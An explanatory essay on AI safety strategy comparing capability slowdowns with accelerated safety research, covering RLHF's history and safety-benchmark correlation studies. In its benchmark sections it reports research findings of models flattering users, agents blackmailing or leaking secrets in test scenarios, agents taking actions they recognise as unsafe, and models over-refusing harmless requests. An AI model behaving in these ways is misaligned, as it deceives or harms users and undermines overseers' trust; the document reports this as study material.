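# Slowing AI capabilities or accelerating AI safety: how the two framings guide action

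## Two ways to narrow the gap between capabilities and safety

Many researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, if it becomes very powerful before anyone knows how to control it. People who want to prevent this describe the task in two ways. Some want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Others want to accelerate safety research, meaning work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. This research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a system's internals why it behaves as it does) and testing for dangerous abilities. Both groups want safety to keep up with capabilities, but they fund different projects, take different jobs and ask governments for different laws.

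Capability restraint is any deliberate limit on how fast or how far capabilities advance. A pause temporarily stops improvement of the most capable models, while pacing slows their advance without stopping it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed using pacing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios in *First look* (2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. The group's researchers think people cannot prevent it but can slow it enough for the world to get ready.

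### The arithmetic of the gap

Suppose that capabilities advance by 1 unit a month and safety by 0.6, where one unit of safety is the amount needed to make one unit of capability safe. The gap grows by 0.4 units a month, or 4.8 units a year. Slowing capabilities to 0.8 units a month cuts the yearly growth to 12 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2.4 units. Raising safety to 0.8 instead also cuts it to 12 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.4 units. Doing both stops the gap from growing.

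In this toy example, the gap after a year is the same whether we slow capabilities or accelerate safety research, but the resulting worlds differ. With slower capabilities, AI has advanced 9.6 units and safety 7.2. With faster safety research, the figures are 12 and 9.6. Someone who distrusts the safety estimates will prefer the world with the weaker AI, while someone waiting for a new medicine will probably prefer the other. Nobody has a real scale for measuring either quantity, so the numbers only illustrate how outcomes can differ when the gap is the same.

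Accelerating safety works less well when the research also raises capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product, a side effect called a capability externality. If the research that adds 0.2 units of monthly safety progress also adds 0.1 units to monthly capabilities progress, the gap grows by 3.6 units in the year instead of 2.4. If it adds 0.2 to both, the gap grows as much as it would have without the extra research.

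Slowing AI capabilities could also slow safety research, because researchers may need capable models to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) from the period after it exists but before anyone deploys it widely. In the first period, researchers can study only precursors. Once they have AGI, they can run it in confinement, probe how it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns.

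That schedule is an assumption that nobody can test yet. If it is roughly right, a slowdown today also slows safety research, and a month of delay is worth more late than early. In the toy example, a cut of 0.2 in capabilities that also cuts safety by 0.1 again leaves the gap growing by 3.6 units a year. A plan to hurry until systems are nearly dangerous and then stop would require developers to stop when the rewards are closest and their rivals are most tempted to carry on. Bostrom thinks a late pause may be easier to choose than a slower approach in at least some scenarios, but it is not obvious that competition would ease then.

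Waiting also brings harms and risks that the gap between capabilities and safety does not measure. People keep dying of diseases that better AI might cure, and wars or engineered pandemics could break out in the meantime.

### What people do under each framing

For years, people worried about AI mostly chose safety research. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues met the huge difficulty of building a safe superintelligence with enthusiasm, yet dismissed slowing down as too hard because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Her first guess was that slowing down was "probably" right, but she did not claim to know, and she wanted people to think about it before ruling it out. A campaigner made a similar complaint in *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed partly to effective altruists (EA), who try to do as much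 good as possible with their money and careers. The campaigner wrote that those who spoke up for deceleration seemed to get an implicit label of "fringe" or "radical".

Grace's list of ways to slow AI is mostly mundane, ranging from choosing a different job to restricting the trade in chips. She pointed out that people tend to picture either terrorism or a utopian world treaty instead. The table lists such steps beside their counterparts in safety research.

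| | Slowing capabilities | Accelerating safety |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Declines work that advances the most capable models, and persuades colleagues to do the same | Works on alignment, interpretability or testing |
| Funder | Withholds money from general AI progress and pays for advocacy or research on treaties | Pays for safety researchers and for the computing power they need |
| Company | Publishes less that helps rivals, and agrees with them on conditions for stopping | Moves staff and computing power to safety, and lets outside researchers study its models |
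| Government | Restricts chips or large training runs, and negotiates limits with other states | Funds safety research and protective technology, and sets up testing institutes |
| Campaigner | Demands a pause or a treaty, and tries to attach a stigma to reckless development | Demands bigger safety budgets and published test results |
| What counts as success | Dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would have, in every country | Protective methods work on the most capable models, and developers use them in time |
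| Typical failure | Less careful developers take the lead, or the delay ends with little safety gained | The research speeds up capabilities, or its methods fail on later models |

The company row is hard to act on. Grace records a common worry that criticism and regulation slow the most careful developers and let reckless ones reach advanced AI first. A company that stops alone may just lose its place. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a 2026 interview that fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could probably slow the race if they all agreed. The company heads, he said, "only want to do the non-unilateral things". He advised governments to slow the race now.

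Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. States could cheat on an agreement, or build an extensive system of control to enforce it. Hardware and methods could keep improving during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, a problem known as overhang. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. He also says that a failed call for a pause might bring more money to safety research, as the more acceptable alternative.

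### Differential technological development

The idea of combining the two approaches predates the current debate. In the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. Bans get violated, and a single violation involving something like a self-replicating nanobot could end humanity. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore argued that they should "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that counter the dangers of others. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

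In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom responded to the objection that such efforts are futile because somebody will eventually build anything that can be built. Even if this is true, he argued, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noted that scientists call it futile to cut research funding but almost never call it futile to increase it. The online summary *Differential technological development* collects the relevant passages.

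*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reworked the idea for governments, research funders and companies. Its model was climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from fossil fuels. The paper proposed delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk, and advancing three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes. This requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change its timing. The paper found that both are sometimes possible, and offered the approach as one lens among others.

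Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, later asked when prohibition works. His chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which shares the paper's main title, compares cases from margarine to nuclear weapons. Bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, costly and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, such as when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Advanced AI is a mixed case by these tests. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and states want the results. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, and he gives more attention to speeding up protection.

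A ban can delay a technology even if some people evade it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning and geoengineering. Another of her examples shows how much harm caution can do. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while by her figure it killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

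Differential technological development therefore covers both framings, since slowing capabilities and accelerating safety both affect which arrives first. It is less helpful for deciding which technologies to accelerate and which to slow. One of Nielsen's examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive technology would make a country more willing to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today, though he has come to think it at least plausible that protecting the world will require it. Classification is harder still within AI, because a single research result can advance both safety and capabilities.

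### State hazard and step hazard

Whether a delay reduces danger depends on how the danger builds up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two patterns, which he called state risks and step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to him.

A state hazard is a danger that grows with the time spent in a situation. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. In AI, state hazard is the danger that builds up for each month a model of a given capability exists. If a model can help criminals break into hospital computers, each month it exists gives them another month to try, whether or not a better model follows.

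A step hazard is the danger that comes from moving to a new situation. In AI, each advance in capability adds this kind of danger, however long the advance takes. Suppose the first superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control. Building it in ten years instead of five doesn't change that chance unless somebody uses the extra five years to lower it. Slowing capabilities and accelerating safety are therefore hard to separate in practice, because a slowdown reduces a step hazard only if people use the added time to make AI safer.

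A pause prevents new steps but leaves existing models in the world, so their state hazard continues. It also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the creation of superintelligence as a step, and asteroids and nuclear war as states. A well-aligned superintelligence might end those other dangers. He therefore favours delay only as long as another year of alignment work removes more risk from AI than the year adds from everything else.

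Bostrom's view moved in that direction. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early, as protection. By 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of online notes on the book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. On that view there is little reason to hurry if the goal is to minimise the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future.

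### The case against any slowing

Some people reject that proviso and hold that nobody should slow AI at all, because its benefits are large and more people will die if they are delayed. Bostrom's 2026 paper contains a detailed version of this argument, without reaching that conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 5 million a month, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease later.

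Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

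That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%. The figure also depends on comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows waiting to make the launch safer, the best delay is typically a few years at most, though it is longer if the danger starts very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases, he prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In several of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up the early stage.

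The deeper disagreement is over whose lives count. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who already exist. Bostrom (2003) had calculated that, for a utilitarian who also counts everyone who might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A critic in the online discussion of the 2026 paper expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of ethics in isolation and would not defend it as his view all things considered.

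Not all existing people accept the bargain either. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Olle Häggström worries at 58 that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Some people who oppose slowing AI don't expect superintelligence soon. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that opponents of a 2026 open letter on pacing want AI to go "fast", but that their idea of fast, though extreme by historical standards, is "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over decades has much less reason to want to slow it than someone who expects superintelligence in a few years.

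## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it, hoping to make AI safer. RLHF also made language models far more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work on RLHF did more good than harm.

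### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A reward function scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This method suits a game with points but is much harder to apply to a task like cleaning a table, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table in terms of a robot's sensors. With a rough formula, the system tends to learn behaviour that raises the score without doing what anyone wanted.

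Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score, r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

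P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the robot practises and the reward model scores its attempts, so people don't have to watch them all. People keep comparing new clips during training, which stops the robot from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

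Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
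3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The result was InstructGPT. Its training rewards answers the contractors like, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If an answer looks better than it is, the contractors may rank it highly, and the model will learn to produce more like it. Some safety researchers therefore worry that RLHF hides problems instead of fixing them.

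### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work at OpenAI, expected the simple version of RLHF to fail eventually, because human feedback stops being a good guide once AI systems do things that people can't evaluate. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong later. A working version of RLHF would give them a reason to care about those later problems.

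Geoffrey Irving, who in 2026 urged governments to slow the AI race, joined OpenAI in 2017 and built a larger team to try RLHF on language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Christiano took over. Some of the team began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

RLHF gave customers a much better product for little extra computation. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers 85% of the time. The RLHF training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger did.

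ChatGPT let the public chat for free with a model trained this way. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Christiano's defence

That same January, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He argued that researchers usually have to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. It is hard to persuade anyone that RLHF will fail subtly if nobody has built it, and researchers can learn more about its failures by building it and studying how it fails. Many more ambitious proposals, including debate, also need a reward model that can learn from scarce human judgements.

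He thought the side effects were small. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contributions to be a small part of its progress.

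Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would then have jumped when they noticed, which is a form of overhang. He compared holding RLHF back to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He did not defend everything called RLHF, however, and he wrote that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

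In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not one of the top 10. He thought the work might have brought powerful AI a few days closer, and he called both estimates wild guesses.

A critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of that to RLHF. The critic put total investment at $200–500 billion in 2023, which makes the increase 2–5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure. He estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

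The critic's own estimate was 8–16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. Another reason was that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which the critic considered less careful than the existing AGI companies.

How much sooner AGI arrives depends on how long the speedup lasts. If AGI is ten years away at the current pace, progress that is 2% faster for one year brings it about a week closer. If progress stays 2% faster until AGI arrives, it comes about ten weeks earlier. A short burst of enthusiasm would support something like Christiano's figure, while a lasting race could support the critic's. The companies have kept racing since, but nobody knows how hard they would have raced without ChatGPT.

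### Conjecture's reply

The AI safety company Conjecture answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023). Conjecture grants that advancing capabilities may sometimes be necessary, but demands overwhelming evidence that the gain for alignment is worth it. AI companies already reward capability work with money and prestige, so people will find plausible reasons for it much faster than reasons against it. A single group can also go ahead without asking anyone else.

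Conjecture also argued that small gains made early have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. This is only partly right. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1%. They will stay 1% higher than they would have been, so the absolute difference will keep growing. But every later milestone will arrive only about five days early, whether the discovery came in 2017 or 2022. To bring milestones much further forward, the discovery would have to raise the growth rate, for example by attracting investors.

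Conjecture's better argument is that decisions excused one at a time have a combined effect. Suppose ten safety teams could each publish the same commercially useful method, and each knows that another will publish it anyway. No team's decision makes a difference on its own, but if all ten held back, the method would arrive later. "Someone else would do it" excuses the whole group only if people outside it would have published the method just as soon.

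### Would others soon have done the same work?

The idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues listed about ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two of them. Their main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and harder tasks. By 2022 other groups had used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and story writing. With so many people working on similar methods, someone else would very likely have tried it on a large language model.

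It is less clear that they would have done so soon. According to Christiano's critic, Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory with its own RLHF system at the end of 2022, and many of its people came from OpenAI. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had since moved there. If a company with no such ties had adopted RLHF independently, that would be better evidence that the method was bound to appear. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

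Conjecture's example of a neglected idea was chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread. Companies then trained their models to reason this way and got much better results. Useful ideas can apparently go unused for years, even when they take almost no effort to try.

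Companies might also have reached a similar product by imitation alone, without RLHF. In a direct comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good answers. RLHF therefore gave a clear advantage, though much of the improvement over plain GPT-3 came from imitation. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public in early 2023 and, by an outsider's guess, was trained without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training data, so Bing is weak evidence.

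There is good evidence that others would eventually have developed RLHF, but only weak evidence that they would have done so within months. If others would have built it a year later, the safety project gave companies a better product and alignment researchers a new tool a year early. One commenter concluded that the work was neutral at best if others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and sometimes in a better way.

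In that case, it matters what alignment researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only on later models, which he considered the most compelling argument against his work's impact. He had expected techniques like debate to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. So safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

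### Measuring the balance between safety and capabilities

Nobody can know how AI would have developed without RLHF, but researchers can at least measure the effects of a new method. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. They warned that when a safety project also advances general capabilities, this can cancel out its benefit.

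Suppose two new methods each raise a model's score on a safety test from 50 to 70. The first leaves the model's general abilities unchanged, while the second makes the model better at everything. Only the first has clearly made the model safer, because a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave training on human preferences as an example of the second kind. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them may simply become smarter.

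They recommended measuring how much a method improves a safety measure and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in Atari games. The method passes if it improves safety by more than its increase in capabilities would have produced anyway. Especially cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged. For example, some methods improve anomaly detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data) with little effect on accuracy, even though more accurate models are usually better at it.

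Hendrycks and Mazeika also argued that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities to study future dangers, because the rest of the field will do that anyway and there are plenty of neglected safety problems to work on meanwhile. Christiano's defence relies on the same assumption, that others will do the capability work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended leaving it to them. They also doubted that a well-meaning company could help by racing ahead, since it probably couldn't keep a large lead.

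### The "Safetywashing" study

Two years later, Hendrycks and other researchers checked whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure anything separate from capabilities. If every larger model automatically does better on a safety benchmark, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is named after this practice.

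They tested 27 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had further training to follow instructions. The models included versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. All are now old and far weaker than the leading models, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

To measure capabilities, the researchers ran every model on 12 benchmarks:

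- general knowledge and science: MMLU, MedQA and ARC Challenge
- mathematics: GSM8K and MATH
- logic and difficult reasoning: LogiQA and BBH
- common sense and language: PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA and LAMBADA

They put the results of each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to weight the 12 results so that their sum varied as much as possible from model to model, and used that sum as each model's capability score. Among chat models, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

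Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability scores is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. The researchers called anything below 0.40 low. The table gives their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

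| Area | Benchmarks and their correlation with the capability score |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Ethical conduct | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text games) −0.50, Sycophancy (repeating users' opinions back to them) −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ with ambiguous questions −0.37, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, Discrim-Eval 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
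| Supervising AI on questions that are hard for people | GPQA 0.78, QuALITY 0.89 |
| Coping with altered or tricky text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | human-written −0.31, two automated methods −0.43 and −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | biology −0.88, chemistry −0.81, cyberattacks −0.86 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities. Their correlations with training compute were mostly similar. The result in the first row is awkward for RLHF. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people, or AI judges in their place, like a model's answers, and RLHF trains models to produce answers that people like. A better score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a model is safer.

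The negative figures are more worrying because they mean that more capable models did worse. These models knew more about weapons and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They were also better at recognising right and wrong, but this evidently didn't make them act ethically.

Small changes in a benchmark could also change the correlation. Bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions had a low correlation with capabilities, but the correlation was 0.77 on BBQ questions that include enough information to answer them. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure of the same thing had a correlation of 0.20.

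Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capabilities, and that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than greater capabilities would explain. They also called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but their data can't support that claim. A high correlation shows that models have so far tended to improve on a test as they became more capable, not that the problem is unimportant or that nobody can make progress on it without making a model smarter. The Brier score, for instance, can still help compare methods on a single model.

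### Later studies

Two larger or more specialised studies from 2026 support the central warning but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability tests than with each other. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result companies publish for a new model, was closer to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

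Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious, and general ability didn't explain this. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on one test by accepting a lower score on the other, and anyone who sees only one score may mistake excessive caution for safety.

Desai and colleagues also found that the way researchers mark a test can affect its rankings more than its subject does. Tests in which another AI model marks free-text answers tended to produce similar rankings, even when one was about refusal and another about reasoning. A shared format may also explain some of the correlations in the 2024 study, since many of its capability and safety benchmarks used multiple-choice questions.

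The other study concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of just answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 a knowledge score based on MMLU and GPQA. The 2024 study had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark but argued that it measures capabilities, and its use here fits that argument. The knowledge score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks. Its correlation with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets was −0.44 among 21 models, but just −0.16 among 40 models.

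The change from −0.44 to −0.16 shows that a correlation across only 20 or so models is weak evidence. In an even clearer example, Wang and colleagues found that scores on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on who made them. This suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capabilities, although they tested only a few models from each developer.

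*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives some further preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be more dangerous. In several benchmarks, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. Agents also recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, much as the 2024 models could recognise right and wrong without acting on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, so they would not show how much harm such actions might do.

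### Auditing a project

InstructGPT is a good test of the 2022 proposal because OpenAI published figures for both sides. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was more toxic when a user asked for toxic text.

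However, RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reversed most of the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process. On benchmarks like these, RLHF had almost no capability externality and might have passed Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Yet it affected customers more than a 100-fold increase in model size did. The benchmarks didn't reflect this because RLHF made existing abilities much easier to use. An audit should therefore also estimate how much money and competition a method will attract.

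Suppose a laboratory is considering a similar project today and expects others to publish the same method a year from now. If it publishes now, 100 safety researchers will use the method during that year and become 20% more productive, which adds 20 researcher-years of safety work. If it instead shares the method privately with 40 of them, the gain is 8 researcher-years.

If there are 300 safety researchers in total, each week that dangerous AI arrives earlier loses 300/52, or about 5.8, researcher-years of safety work. If publishing brings dangerous AI forward by w weeks, the net gain is 20 − 5.8w researcher-years. If private sharing causes only a tenth of the acceleration, because the method stays out of products, its net gain is 8 − 0.58w. The table uses three values of w. Half a week is close to Christiano's guess about his own work, two weeks is the top of his estimate for 2–5% more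 investment, and 12 weeks is the middle of his critic's range. The other inputs are invented.

| Acceleration if the laboratory publishes | Publish | Share privately | Don't do the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week | +17.1 researcher-years | +7.7 | 0 |
| 2 weeks | +8.5 | +6.8 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | −49.2 | +1.1 | 0 |

Publishing is the best choice if it accelerates dangerous AI by less than about 2.3 weeks. Above that, private sharing is better. Christiano's and his critic's estimates are on opposite sides of this threshold, so the laboratory couldn't decide using better benchmarks alone. If others would have published in six months instead of a year, the gains and the acceleration would both roughly halve, and each figure in the table would halve without changing sign.

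Someone who prioritizes accelerating safety would probably do the project and publish it. The 20 researcher-years are fairly easy to foresee, but the acceleration is speculative. Publication also lets outsiders check that a company is doing the safety work it promised. This person would withhold the method only given good evidence that it would set off a race.

Someone whose priority is to slow capabilities would start from the 12-week row. They might add that safety work is probably worth more in the last weeks before dangerous AI than today. If each lost week counts double, publishing stops being the best choice at just over one week of acceleration. They would share the method privately if they trusted the recipients to keep it out of products, and drop the project otherwise. A company that sells AI models is a poor candidate for private sharing, because it would have to leave a profitable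 improvement unused while its rivals looked for the same thing. It also has a reason to underestimate the acceleration, so it should ask people with no stake in the product to estimate it.

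## Using AI systems to speed up safety research

Christiano had expected RLHF to fail once AI systems did things that people couldn't evaluate. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* proposed a way round this. OpenAI announced a new team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It would then run this system on vast amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) and use it to align more capable successors.

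Using AI systems to speed up safety research has become a leading proposal for making superintelligence safe. Alignment researchers are scarce and take years to train, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has the chips.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF. They planned to have AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their tests caught them. They gave themselves four years. Later that month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded by arguing for slowing AI capabilities in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

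OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but the team lasted less than a year. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never came back to work after Altman returned. He formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI moved the remaining members of the roughly 25-person team to other jobs in the company.

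*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got anything close to the promised 20%. It received a far smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

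Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the shortage began before the attempt to fire Altman. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

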